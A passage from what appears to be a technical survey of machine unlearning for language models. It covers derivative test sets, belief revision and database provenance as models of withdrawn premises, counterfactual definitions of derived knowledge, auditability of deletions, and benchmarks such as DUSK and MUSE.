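One objection to a derivative set is that the request named only the forget set, so a developer who has dealt with the forget set has met the request. Thaker and colleagues, like Yoon and colleagues, would reserve the word "unlearning" for the data-level goal and call the suppression of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". Jia and colleagues accept part of the objection. They don't think a derivative set is needed if the goal is to delete exact items, such as someone's personal details.

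Derivative sets are useful even if the only aim is to remove the data, since data-level unlearning also has to remove whatever a model retrained without that data would lack. Lizzo and Heck tested this kind of unlearning on a version of TOFU translated into several languages. After they unlearned the fictitious authors in English, Llama 3 met the benchmark's standard for forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian, but failed it when the questions were in Hindi script. Someone who had asked for the removal of their personal details would hardly call that a success. The study mainly covers one unlearning method and invented facts, so real personal data may behave differently. The purpose of the request mainly changes the target score. The retrained model's score is the right target if the aim is to remove data, and a lower score may be right if the knowledge itself has to be removed.

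Needing a derivative set for evaluation doesn't mean developers should add it to the forget set. Jia and colleagues compare this to training on a validation set, which spoils the test without necessarily improving the unlearning. It may also damage retained knowledge. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines requests that include data the model never memorised, and finds that under gradient ascent those items contribute little to forgetting and cause most of the harm to retained knowledge.

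An incomplete derivative set can still expose a failure. One well-chosen counterexample is enough to show that a score is misleading, and Jia and colleagues think about 100 sentences are enough for a test. They agree with the objection that a complete set would be as hard to build as unlearning itself. Its questions would have to cover everything that anyone could infer from the forget set, and a developer who could list all of that would have solved much of the original problem.

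Passing a test made of deliberately difficult cases tells us much less than failing it. Such a test can't show how common failures are, and a model may pass because the tester missed the knowledge that survived. Adding more items helps only up to a point. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model there is another that gives identical outputs on every input but also contains all the original model's internal features, connected to the output with weights of zero. No set of questions could distinguish the two. This matters most if outsiders can obtain the parameters and train the model further. If people can only query the model, identical outputs may be all that the requester needs.

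Finally, a poor score on a derivative set may be the fault of the unlearning method rather than the metric. Jia and colleagues reply that a metric for copyright or safety should report the worst case across the forget set and related data, so a metric that misses the method's failure is inadequate. SUITE provides better evidence for this than the fan-fiction experiment does. Peleg and colleagues unlearned 25 facts about the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster from a small Llama model. On direct questions, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU each still revealed 8% of the facts. When the test also included reversed and indirect questions, the figure was 12% for NPO and 100% for RMU. A metric based on direct questions could not have detected that RMU was clearly the worse method here.

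A test can also supply the knowledge it is meant to detect. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some evaluations give a model so much new information that they may re-teach it what it had forgotten. A single question can also reveal much of the fact being tested. One of SUITE's reversed questions asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, so the model only has to name the shuttle. To measure how much such questions reveal, a tester would have to put them to a model that had never seen the forgotten data.

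## How logic and databases treat conclusions from a withdrawn premise

Suppose a model has unlearned who employs Ada but still outputs that she is in Ghent. Whether this is a failure depends on what should happen to a conclusion when one of its premises is withdrawn. Logicians and database researchers studied this question long before large language models existed. Their answers are exact but conflict with one another, and most require information that a neural network doesn't keep.

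Two sentences are enough to show the disagreement: $d$, "Ada works for Brill", and $d \to c$, "If Ada works for Brill, she works in Ghent". The second is $r_1$, the rule about Brill's staff, applied to Ada.

### Contracting a set of beliefs

*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) introduced AGM, the standard theory of belief revision. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set $K$ that contains everything that follows from its members. Contracting $K$ by a belief $p$ gives a smaller set of the same kind, written $K \div p$, that doesn't contain $p$. Contraction is closer to unlearning than to editing, because it doesn't replace the removed belief.

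To carry out a contraction, the agent finds the largest subsets of $K$ that don't imply $p$, selects the best of them by some ranking, and keeps only what the selected subsets have in common. If $K$ consists of $d$, $d \to c$ and their consequences, and no other facts are considered, there are two such subsets when the agent removes $d$. One consists of $c$ and its consequences. The other consists of $d \leftrightarrow c$ (Ada works for Brill if and only if she works in Ghent) and its consequences. An agent who selects only the first subset still believes that Ada works in Ghent, while an agent who selects the second, or both, does not. AGM allows all three choices, so whether the agent keeps $c$ depends on the ranking as well as the logic.

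The most disputed AGM postulate is recovery, which requires that an agent who gives up $p$ and later accepts it again gets all the original beliefs back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later tells him that she did have a child. Recovery requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

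Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, a later paper with the same main title, shows that the problem comes from recovery. If an agent loses $y$ when giving up $x$, recovery requires $y$ to return when $x$ does, so the contracted set must still contain the conditional $x \to y$.

Such a leftover would matter in unlearning. Suppose Ada's document also said that she is Brill's accountant. Contraction by $d$ removes this belief, because it implies $d$, but recovery preserves the conditional that if Ada works for Brill, she is its accountant. Anyone who learned her employer elsewhere could then infer her job. A model retrained without the document would have no basis for that conditional. The problem is hard to avoid while keeping $K$ closed under logical consequence. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in July 2026 still describes constructing a plausible contraction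 without recovery for such sets as an open issue.

### Merely derived beliefs

Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to believing that Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. AGM puts both beliefs in the same set, although nobody would hold the second for its own sake. A belief base contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently of others. Everything else that follows from the base is merely derived, and is removed automatically when the base no longer implies it.

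If the base is $\{d,\ d \to c\}$, the largest subset that doesn't imply $d$ is $\{d \to c\}$. This subset doesn't imply $c$, the claim that Ada works in Ghent, so the agent stops believing it. If the agent has also read $c$ in the staff directory, $c$ is itself in the base and stays there.

The bases $\{d,\ d \to c\}$ and $\{d,\ c\}$ have the same consequences, so two agents who held them would agree on every question about Ada. If both withdraw $d$, the second agent still believes $c$ but the first does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such bases statically but not dynamically equivalent. For unlearning, this means that a model's original answers, however many a tester collects, can't determine what it should answer after $d$ is gone. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, similarly argue that a theory of belief revision needs the arguments that support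 an agent's beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves and the logical relations between them.

Contracting a base can require deleting more than one sentence. If the base also contains $r_3$ (Ben works for Brill) and $r_4$ (Ada and Ben have the same employer), it still implies $d$ after $d$ is deleted. Kernel contraction finds every minimal set of sentences that implies $d$, here $\{d\}$ and $\{r_3, r_4\}$, and removes at least one sentence from each. Research on deep unlearning, discussed later, looks for small removals of the same kind.

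These extra removals can lead to others. Fermé quotes a "filtering condition" that the logician André Fuhrmann proposed in 1991, which says that if an agent gives up a sentence to block a derivation, it should also give up whatever it believed "just because" of that sentence. So if the agent gives up $r_3$ to protect Ada's secret, it must also stop believing that Ben works in Ghent, unless it has another reason to believe this, even though nobody asked it to forget anything about Ben. Gärdenfors limits such losses with the criterion that beliefs independent of a change should remain intact. *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence*, by Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues, examines what dependence means for a belief base, where redundant sentences produce different types of dependence.

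### Keeping the reasons

A program can apply these ideas if it records how it reached each conclusion. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system keeps such records, which he called reasons or justifications, and uses them to trace the consequences of a change. Leaving Ben aside, the entry for $c$ would have two justifications, one combining $d$ with $r_1$ and the other from the directory. Withdrawing $d$ invalidates the first, but the program can keep $c$ because the second still holds.

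The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected to this as an account of human reasoning. He argued that people usually can't remember their original reasons for a belief and shouldn't try to. He thought a person could reasonably keep a belief after losing track of its source, provided it fits with everything else they believe. He also objected to the AGM picture of an agent who believes every consequence of its beliefs, using the principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" (quoted in Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022, *In Defense of Clutter*).

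Harman's account describes a neural network better than Doyle's does, since a network doesn't store the reasons for its conclusions either. But it is a poor guide to deletion, because if Ada has a right to have her document removed, it doesn't help her that a conclusion drawn from the document fits well with the rest of the model's knowledge.

### Logical forgetting

Logicians also use "forgetting" as a technical term, and in this sense it has the opposite effect on $c$. The definition goes back to George Boole. To forget $d$ from a formula $\varphi$, make two copies of the formula, replace $d$ with "true" ($\top$) in one and "false" ($\bot$) in the other, and join them with "or":

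$$\mathrm{forget}(\varphi, d) = \varphi[d/\top] \lor \varphi[d/\bot].$$

Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter extended the idea to first-order logic, which can describe objects and their relations, in 1994. The simple version is enough for Ada. Let $\varphi$ be $d \land (d \to c)$. With $d$ true, the formula reduces to $c$. With $d$ false, the whole formula is false. The result is

$$c \lor \bot = c.$$

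Forgetting $d$ in the base $\{d,\ d \to c\}$ removes the conditional because it mentions $d$, but keeps $c$. Withdrawing $d$ leaves only the conditional, so $c$ is lost.

The results differ because the operations have different purposes. Nayak, Chen and Lin describe forgetting as a projection of knowledge into a less expressive language that cannot state the forgotten item. Any knowledge the language can still express is kept. Discarding a belief, by contrast, means removing it along with some of the beliefs that support it, and logic doesn't determine which ones. Forgetting even preserves inferences that passed through $d$. If Ben's facts imply $d$ and $d$ implies $c$, forgetting $d$ leaves a rule that leads directly from Ben's facts to $c$.

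This would be useful to a company that wants to drop one field from its records but keep everything it has inferred from that field. It would be a bad way to handle Susan's request, because the system would keep the facts about Carlos's trip to her party. The system could no longer express where Susan lives, but a reader could infer it from the output.

### Deleting a record from a database

A database can store the results of a query, called a materialised view, to avoid recomputing them each time. The view becomes outdated when someone deletes a record it depends on. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) gives algorithms that compute only the changes to a view. One of them counts the alternative derivations of each result and removes the result only when none are left.

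Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, replace the count with a polynomial that describes the derivations themselves. Each stored record gets a variable. The variables of records used together are multiplied, and alternative derivations are added. If the letters for Ada's facts now stand for the records that contain them, and the database infers Ada's employer from Ben's but not the reverse, her employer has the polynomial $d + r_3 r_4$. Her place of work has

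$$c = (d + r_3 r_4)\,r_1 + r_2 = d\,r_1 + r_1 r_3 r_4 + r_2.$$

Setting a record's variable to zero deletes the record and every derivation that used it, since zero times anything is zero. The other derivations do not change.

| Records deleted | Ada works for Brill | Ada works in Ghent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $d + r_3 r_4$ | $d\,r_1 + r_1 r_3 r_4 + r_2$ |
| $d$ | $r_3 r_4$ | $r_1 r_3 r_4 + r_2$ |
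| $d$ and $r_3$ | 0 | $r_2$ |
| $d$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ | $r_3 r_4$ | 0 |
| $d$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ | 0 | 0 |

With $d$ deleted, the database still implies both Ada's employer and her place of work. That is the correct result for deleting a record, because a database that had never contained $d$ would imply them too. Green and colleagues prove that evaluating the polynomial always gives the same answer as rerunning the query on the changed data, as long as the query only combines records and doesn't depend on the absence of one. Contraction by $d$, however, succeeds only if the employer column reaches zero, which requires deleting $r_3$ or $r_4$ as well. Record deletion corresponds closely to data-level unlearning, and contraction to knowledge-level unlearning.

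Setting all the remaining variables to 1 turns each polynomial back into a count, giving three derivations of $c$ at the start and two once $d$ is gone.

In a 2007 talk, Green and colleagues listed the propagation of deletions among their reasons for studying provenance. Earlier systems often recorded only which records had contributed to a result. In the paper's example, two results both depend on records $r$ and $s$, but have the polynomials $2r^2 + rs$ and $2s^2 + rs$. Deleting $s$ leaves the first result as $2r^2$ and removes the second. A list of contributors would be the same for both results, so it can't show which one survives. For $c$, the list would contain all five of Ada's records, which shows that $d$ contributed but not whether $c$ needs it.

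Counting derivations can also fail when conclusions support each other. Suppose the database can also infer Ben's employer from Ada's, and someone deletes both employment records, $d$ and $r_3$. The database still counts one derivation for each conclusion, from the other, so neither count reaches zero even though no employment record remains. The delete-and-rederive algorithm of Gupta and colleagues avoids this by first deleting more than necessary, then restoring whatever it can derive from the remaining records. Here it would delete both conclusions and restore neither.

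### Lineage in machine learning

Cao and Yang proposed similar bookkeeping for systems that learn. Their "forgetting systems" would track a record's lineage even through statistical processing and let users see it, partly because derived data can expose the original. They cite an attack on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing, in which researchers used the similarities between items and the changes in a user's recommendations to infer what the user had added. The researchers inferred six book purchases per user with 90% accuracy, for over a million users.

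Cao and Yang measured the completeness of unlearning as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one make the same prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. In effect, this measure follows the polynomial rather than the list of contributors, so it does not require removing the whole lineage. Ada's place of work belongs to the lineage of $d$, but a retrained system could still learn it from the directory, so an unlearned system that lost it would score as less complete.

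With some learning methods, it is easy to update what was derived from deleted data. One of the malware detectors in the study uses counts of how many harmful and harmless programs contain each feature. If 40 of 100 harmful programs contain a feature, and the system has to forget one of those 40, the proportion becomes 39 out of 99. The detector then uses the updated counts to choose again which features to rely on, so that choice also reflects the deletion.

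Unlearning is harder for models trained by gradient descent, the incremental method used for neural networks. Cao and Yang suggested subtracting the forgotten item's contribution from the final state and resuming training from there. For a detector of malicious PDF files, this took 2.4 iterations on average, compared with 42 for retraining. They showed that the unlearning is complete if training always converges to a single state, or if retraining might have started from the adjusted state. They expected exceptions to be rare. A large language model generally meets neither condition, because two training runs end in different parameters and no random initialisation would plausibly produce a network that has already learned from $d$.

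### A network without justifications

A language model has no equivalent of Doyle's justifications. Its parameters don't show which of its answers are basic and which are derived, so there is no base to contract and no polynomial in which to set $d$ to zero. A list of the documents that contributed to an answer would be useless, because almost every document affects parameters that the model uses for almost every answer. Cao and Yang mention a milder form of this problem in security software. Tools that track the flow of information typically follow only direct copies, to avoid "taint explosion", in which nearly everything is marked as affected.

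Data also contributes to a network by degrees, whereas in the database $c$ either has a surviving derivation or doesn't. Removing the influence of $d$ from a network might lower the probability of "Ghent" from 90% to 60%, and we would still have to decide whether the model "holds" $c$.

Some of the older ideas still apply to neural networks. A model retrained without $d$ serves as the standard of comparison, like a database that never contained $d$. A network that stored $c$ during training has the equivalent of a materialised view, but no maintenance algorithm to update it. Developers can also keep records outside the network. The shards used by Bourtoule and colleagues are a coarse record of this kind, showing which component models a document could have affected.

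Hase and colleagues doubt that current language models have learned to revise their own beliefs as a person does who drops a rumour and then stops believing what they had concluded from it. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text and later training uses a fixed set of human judgements, so neither requires a model to revise old beliefs in the light of new ones. It is therefore unclear why a few more steps of the same kind of training, on one sentence, would cause a rational revision. The researchers also ask whether a model is an agent with beliefs at all or something more like a database, in which case the developer would have to keep it consistent. However, they cite a study in which models undergoing further training sometimes relied more heavily on sources that had proved informative, which suggests some capacity to weigh evidence.

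One test of how edits spread used an artificial world built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a small model of 83 million parameters trained on 204 million tokens of text about that world. Some properties in this world depend on others, so a person's occupation, for instance, depends on where they were educated. A separate statistical model, fitted to the same text, calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit. One edit gave a woman called Grace Stone Coates a different university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edit changed the language model's answer about her university but not its answer about her occupation.

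This was typical of edits that should have changed a dependent fact. After such edits, the model gave the edited fact correctly every time but the right dependent fact only 1% of the time. It didn't even rate the sentence stating that the edited fact "is true" as likely. That failure may have little to do with editing, because the model's probabilities for logically related sentences were already inconsistent before any edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

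The experiment replaced facts rather than deleting them. If a developer only deletes the university, the model should ideally assign less confidence to the occupation, which is harder to score than a change of answer. The training text also stated people's occupations directly, while the ideal reasoner predicted them from the occupations of everyone with the same education. The language model may therefore have kept "Hollywood producer" because the training text stated it, just as a model trained on the directory would still place Ada in Ghent.

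## Derived knowledge as what the model would lack without the data

A network keeps no record of which answers depend on which documents, but a developer can compare it with a model retrained without the forget set. This approach defines derived knowledge as whatever the original model has and the retrained model lacks. The definition doesn't rely on rules of inference, so it also covers a prose style or a skill in mathematics. If models trained on document $d$ answer that Ada is in Ghent and models trained without it do not, the answer is derived from $d$, whether the models stored it during training or work it out when asked.

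Let $A$ be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let $f_x$ be a model's output on a question $x$, such as the probability it gives to "Ghent". The knowledge derived from $F$ that affects this answer is then

$$\Delta_F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f_x(A(D))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f_x(A(R))\right].$$

The averages allow for differences between training runs on the same data. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use a version for single training examples, called the memorisation score. It is the probability that a model trained on all the data labels an example correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example.

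### Comparing distributions of models

An average can hide a good deal. Suppose half the models that come out of an unlearning procedure are certain that Ada works for Brill and the other half have never heard of her. Their average could match that of retrained models which all think it about as likely as not. The usual definition of approximate unlearning therefore compares whole distributions. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, state it for an unlearning procedure $U$, which takes the original model and the forget set. For every forget set $F$ and every set of models $O$,

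$$\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(R)\in O]+\delta,$$

$$\Pr[A(R)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in O]+\delta.$$

$O$ can be any group of models, such as all those that answer "Brill" when asked for Ada's employer. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small extra difference. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, if 5% of retrained models answer "Brill", at most 6.5% of unlearned models may. If 90% of retrained models correctly answer a question about a retained fact, at least 80% of unlearned models must too. The definition therefore rules out forgetting too much as well as too little. When both numbers are zero, unlearning is exact.

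Nobody can check these inequalities directly for a large network, since the distributions have as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Researchers compare outputs instead. One strict test, U-LiRA, measures how well an attacker can tell from a model's outputs whether an item is a forgotten one or one that the model never saw. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a model reduced to random guessing would pass, because it treats both kinds of item alike. Their own metric, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), compares unlearned models with a reference:

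$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_x(\mathrm{safe}(F))\,\big\|\,f_x(U(A(D),F))\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{safe}(F)$ is a distribution of models that never saw the forget set, usually retrained ones. The output $f_x$ is the classifier's margin, roughly how much higher it scores the correct label than the others. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions and is zero when they match. A model that guesses at random does badly on KLoM because retrained models do not guess at random. Georgiev and colleagues used 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, and calculated the metric for forgotten, retained and unseen images. A tester could also calculate it for a derivative set.

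They also call the choice of $\mathrm{safe}(F)$ "somewhat arbitrary". Any useful models that do not depend on $F$ would do, including ones trained by a different method. But this choice affects what counts as derived. A strong reference model might work out Ada's employer from the facts about Ben when a weaker one could not. That knowledge would then look derived from $d$ only in comparison with the weaker model.

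### Estimating the retrained model

Training even one large language model again is expensive, so a way to predict its outputs would be valuable. Georgiev and colleagues use data attribution, which estimates how a model's output would change if its training data were different. They train many small models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula, in which each training item $i$ has a weight $\beta_i(x)$ for its effect on the output for $x$. To predict the output of a model trained without $F$, they start from the original model's output and subtract the weights of the forgotten items:

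$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original model. They then fine-tune that model until its outputs match the predictions.

When $x$ is not in the forget set, these weights almost directly measure derived knowledge, because $\beta_i(x)$ estimates how much item $i$ contributes to the model's answer for a different input. When Georgiev and colleagues dropped these effects between items and kept only each item's effect on itself, the predictions were just as good for random forget sets but worse for sets of related images.

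On two image classification tasks, the full method came close to the quality of complete retraining with a fraction of the computation per request. That figure excludes fitting the weights, which in one experiment involved training between 1,000 and 40,000 models. An estimate that used about a thousandth of the computation gave worse predictions but still produced an effective unlearning method. These were small classifiers, and it would be impractical to train a thousand large language models to find out what one document contributed.

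### Shared features and particular details

Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, divide what a classifier learned about the forgotten images into a part to keep and a part to remove. They do this with mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X_s$ be an image from the forget set and $X$ an image from the whole collection. Then

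$$I(f(X_s);X_s) = I(f(X_s);X) + I(f(X_s);X_s \mid X).$$

They call the left side the total information that the model captured. The first term on the right is global information, carried by features that many images share, such as the body shape of a cat. The second term is subset-specific information, such as one cat's unusual fur pattern. Unlearning should remove the fur pattern and keep the body shape.

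The equation is a general identity, but reading its two terms as shared features and memorised details is an interpretation. Spartalis and colleagues do not measure either term, because that would take too much computation. They use accuracy as a substitute. The unlearned model should classify the forgotten images as accurately as the original model classifies similar images it was not trained on. Their method reaches this target by making the model's predictions on the forgotten images less confident.

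This split differs slightly from the one that retraining produces. Suppose a quarter of all the cat pictures are in the forget set. The original model probably recognises cats a little better than a retrained model would, because it learned from more of them. LoTUS is designed to keep that improvement, while retraining would lose it. The split also works only if enough cat pictures remain. If the forget set contains every cat picture, the global information about cats has to go too, and Spartalis and colleagues treat that as a separate task. Whether even a cat's body shape counts as derived from the forgotten pictures therefore depends on which other pictures stay in the data.

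### When two documents state the same fact

A fact, like a shape, can have several sources. Suppose a newspaper report, $d'$, also states that Ada works for Brill, and ignore the route through Ben. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Documents in the training data | Probability that the model answers "Brill" |
|---|---|
| Both $d$ and $d'$ | 0.95 |
| Only one of them | 0.93 |
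| Neither | 0.04 |

Deleting either document alone lowers the probability by 0.02, but deleting both lowers it by 0.91. Under the counterfactual definition, the model derived almost nothing from $d$ or $d'$ alone, but nearly everything it knows about Ada's employer from the two together. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their usual example is a victim hit by two marksmen at once, when either shot alone would have been fatal.

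If the requests arrive one after the other, the effect of each deletion depends on the order. Deleting $d$ first removes 0.02, and deleting $d'$ later removes 0.89. A developer could miss the second effect if they checked each request separately. Suppose they compare the original model with one retrained without $d$, find hardly any difference, and leave the model as it is. When the request for $d'$ arrives, they compare the original model with one retrained without $d'$ but with $d$, and again find hardly any difference. They have now approved both deletions, but the model still answers "Brill" with probability 0.95 instead of 0.04. To avoid this, the reference model for each new request has to be retrained without the data in that request and all earlier ones.

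A linear attribution formula goes wrong in the other direction because it assumes that the effects of separate documents add up. If each random subset includes each document half the time, the weight of $d$ is the average of its effect when $d'$ is present (0.02) and when $d'$ is absent (0.89), or 0.455, and $d'$ has the same weight. The formula correctly predicts 0.04 for deleting both documents, but about 0.5 for deleting one, when the true figure is 0.93. This is a toy case, and when Georgiev and colleagues applied the formula to margins, their predictions closely matched the outputs of classifiers they actually retrained.

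One could instead attribute a fact to a group of documents if removing the whole group removes the fact but removing only part of it does not. Here that group is $\{d, d'\}$. A provenance polynomial would list the two documents as alternative derivations. For a network, someone would have to find such groups by retraining, and the number of possible groups doubles with every document.

Overdetermination seems to be common in ordinary data. Zhao and colleagues made a forget set from the 3,000 training images with the lowest memorisation scores. After unlearning with several of the methods, the models still classified these images very accurately. A model retrained without the images would too, since the remaining images are enough to work out the labels. The original model, without any unlearning, matched the retrained one well, but it matched very poorly when the forget set contained the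 3,000 most memorised images. A developer could therefore meet the definition without doing anything when many other items support the material to be forgotten.

### Whether parameters can prove a deletion

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) ask whether a developer who holds two identical records may leave the model alone when someone asks for one of them to be unlearned. They compare training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants a block back, the builder could return the spare without changing the castle.

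A dishonest developer can claim to have unlearned an item without changing the model, even if the item has no duplicate in the training data. Each training step uses only the average of the changes computed from a small batch of items, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average. The developer can go through the training log and replace every batch that contained the item with one that does not contain it but leads to almost the same step. The altered log shows how training on the retain set alone could have produced the existing parameters. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that suitable batches exist for this kind of training, under assumptions about how the data were collected, and they demonstrate forging on standard models and datasets.

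Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final parameters nor a log of every step can prove a deletion. Only a procedure can be said to unlearn, so someone outside the company has to check that the developer ran it. The researchers suggest verifiable computation for this check, in which a computer produces evidence that it carried out a particular program.

This is a strong argument against any definition based on a single finished model. It is weaker against the definition with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which compares two procedures and fixes in advance how training selects its batches, whereas a forger chooses the batches afterwards to reach a known result. But an auditor usually receives one model and cannot tell from it which procedure produced it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise describes definitions based on a retrained model as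 generally not auditable. It replaces the unknown retrained model with a condition of statistical independence that a tester can check, and shows that this condition, together with a limit on lost performance, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

### Content that survives honest retraining

Even if an auditor watches a developer retrain a model without the forgotten data, the new model may still contain the content that somebody wanted to remove. The image generator CommonCanvas is in effect a retrained model for copyright purposes, yet it learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own photographs. Under the counterfactual definition, this ability does not derive from the studio's pictures because it survives without them, though by any ordinary standard it does, since the figures in the photographs were modelled on the studio's character.

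Bogen and colleagues explain why this matters in US copyright law, where independent creation is a defence against infringement claims. They call it tempting but incorrect for a company to retrain its model without an artist's work, show that the new model draws much the same picture, and argue that the work had not caused the output. The data may still contain copies of the work or other people's versions of it, so it is very hard to be sure that the new model was trained without it. They are also wary of the opposite argument, in which an artist shows that the picture changes when the work is removed, because two models trained on identical data can draw different pictures too. Comparing many models of each kind, as KLoM does, would address the random differences between runs but not the hidden copies.

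Their case of the patient whose health a retrained model can still infer has the same structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.72 and the retrained one gives it 0.70. Only 0.02 counts as derived from the patient's records, and a user learns almost as much as before. Bogen and colleagues suggest that if a system has stored such an inference as a new record, the record can be deleted. If the model can merely make the inference, suppressing the output may be more suitable.

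The surviving content is often harmless. In a less technical account of their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues mention a sentence from Harry Potter about a man who makes some telephone calls and shouts, which could have come from a comic novel or a legal case. A model that has perfectly unlearned the books may therefore still be able to recite the sentence, and a tester who counts this as a failure would be asking the developer to remove ordinary English.

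### The limits of a retrained reference

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, a study of models that answer questions about pictures, states that a model trained only on the retain set "is not a gold-standard oracle". Its reasons are that the retain set may contain information correlated with the forget set, that the reference model depends on one particular way of training, and that other models trained on the same data could be just as valid.

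The benchmark MMBench is a crude example of the correlation. It has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split also puts about half of the forget questions in the retain set. A model retrained on that retain set would have trained on answers it was never supposed to see. This overdetermination is accidental, and a tester who did not check for duplicates would probably blame the unlearning method.

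With the duplicates removed, the study compared 234 unlearned models with retrained ones. Of the 170 that still performed well on retained questions, 78% were closer to the retrained model's scores than the original model was, but 94% were further from the retrained model in their internal activations than the original was. So whether unlearning had made a model more like a retrained one depended on the measure. The distance in activations is weak evidence that knowledge survived, because fine-tuning can move activations for many reasons. In a second, more worrying experiment, the researchers trained more models with the answer options in shuffled order, then tested them on forgotten science questions with the options rearranged. The unlearned models answered 25% correctly, compared with 6% for the retrained reference.

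### How benchmarks treat shared knowledge

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by controlling which facts appear in more than one document. For *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in its own style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes twelve who appear nowhere else. The task is to unlearn one document, so the model should forget that document's wording and the facts about its twelve unique professors but retain the facts about the sixty shared ones.

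They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on all five documents and another on only the four retained ones, then tried nine unlearning methods on the first copy. The scores below measure overlap with the correct answers, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
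| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

Retraining without the document lowered the model's score by 78.6 points on facts unique to that document but by only 0.3 points on facts it shared with other documents, which shows the effect of overdetermination. No unlearning method came close to matching this result. Gradient ascent removed the most unique facts, but it also removed about half of the shared knowledge. Most methods removed the document's wording more effectively than its facts.

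Some of the damage comes from the experiment's design, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first pass through the data that brought its score on unique retained facts below 70. The stopping rule does not explain why shared facts were usually damaged more than other retained facts. Four remaining documents supported the shared facts, and the original model scored highest on them. The methods apparently suppress whatever the forgotten document contains, regardless of what else supports it.

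*DUSK* also exposes a weakness in tests like U-LiRA. A perfectly unlearned model still contains most of the information in the forgotten document, so it should respond differently to that document than to an unseen one. A test that requires similar responses to both would penalise the correct result. Jeung and colleagues therefore measure the difference relative to the retrained model's.

Real collections do not come with labels for the facts that the forget and retain texts share. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents LUCID, a system designed to find them. LUCID turns both sets of texts into knowledge graphs, in which each fact links two entities by a relation, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts". It removes from the forget graph every fact that also appears in the retain graph, and a language model writes questions about the rest. On MUSE, an unlearning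 benchmark made from news articles and books, this filtering removed 31.7% of the facts from the news articles and 33.7% of those from the books.

After this step, MUSE's original questions about the books covered only 473 facts in the forget graph, down from 2,922. A retrained model could therefore have learned most of the facts they originally covered from the retain set. The count is generous because it includes any fact whose two entities appear in a question, even if the question is about a different relation between them.

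Jiang and colleagues also measured how shared facts affect the results for four unlearning methods on the news articles. Removing these facts reduced the number of answers that counted as remembered by 71–73%, partly because it also reduced the number of questions from 126,224 to 69,609. For the method with the most remembered answers, the share of such answers dropped from about 14% to 7%. The shared facts had also inflated the average overlap with the reference answers by 20–26%. Jiang and colleagues write at one point that this makes unlearning look more effective than it is, but it makes unlearning look less effective, because a high overlap counts as a failure to forget.

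In a manual check, only 76% of the facts LUCID extracted from the news articles and 61% of those from the books were accurate. The system also looks for exact matches, so it misses a shared fact if the two texts express the relation differently. It does not look for facts that follow from the retain set. In Ada's case, it could remove her place of work from the test because the directory states it, but it would not detect that $r_1$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ also imply it.

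The comparison also lacks a retrained model. By the stricter of two measures, the original model answered 4,688 of the 69,609 news questions correctly, and the unlearned models answered between 3,702 and 4,853. Some of these correct answers may be guesses or may come from the model's earlier training. Without a retrained model, nobody can tell how many result from a failure to unlearn.

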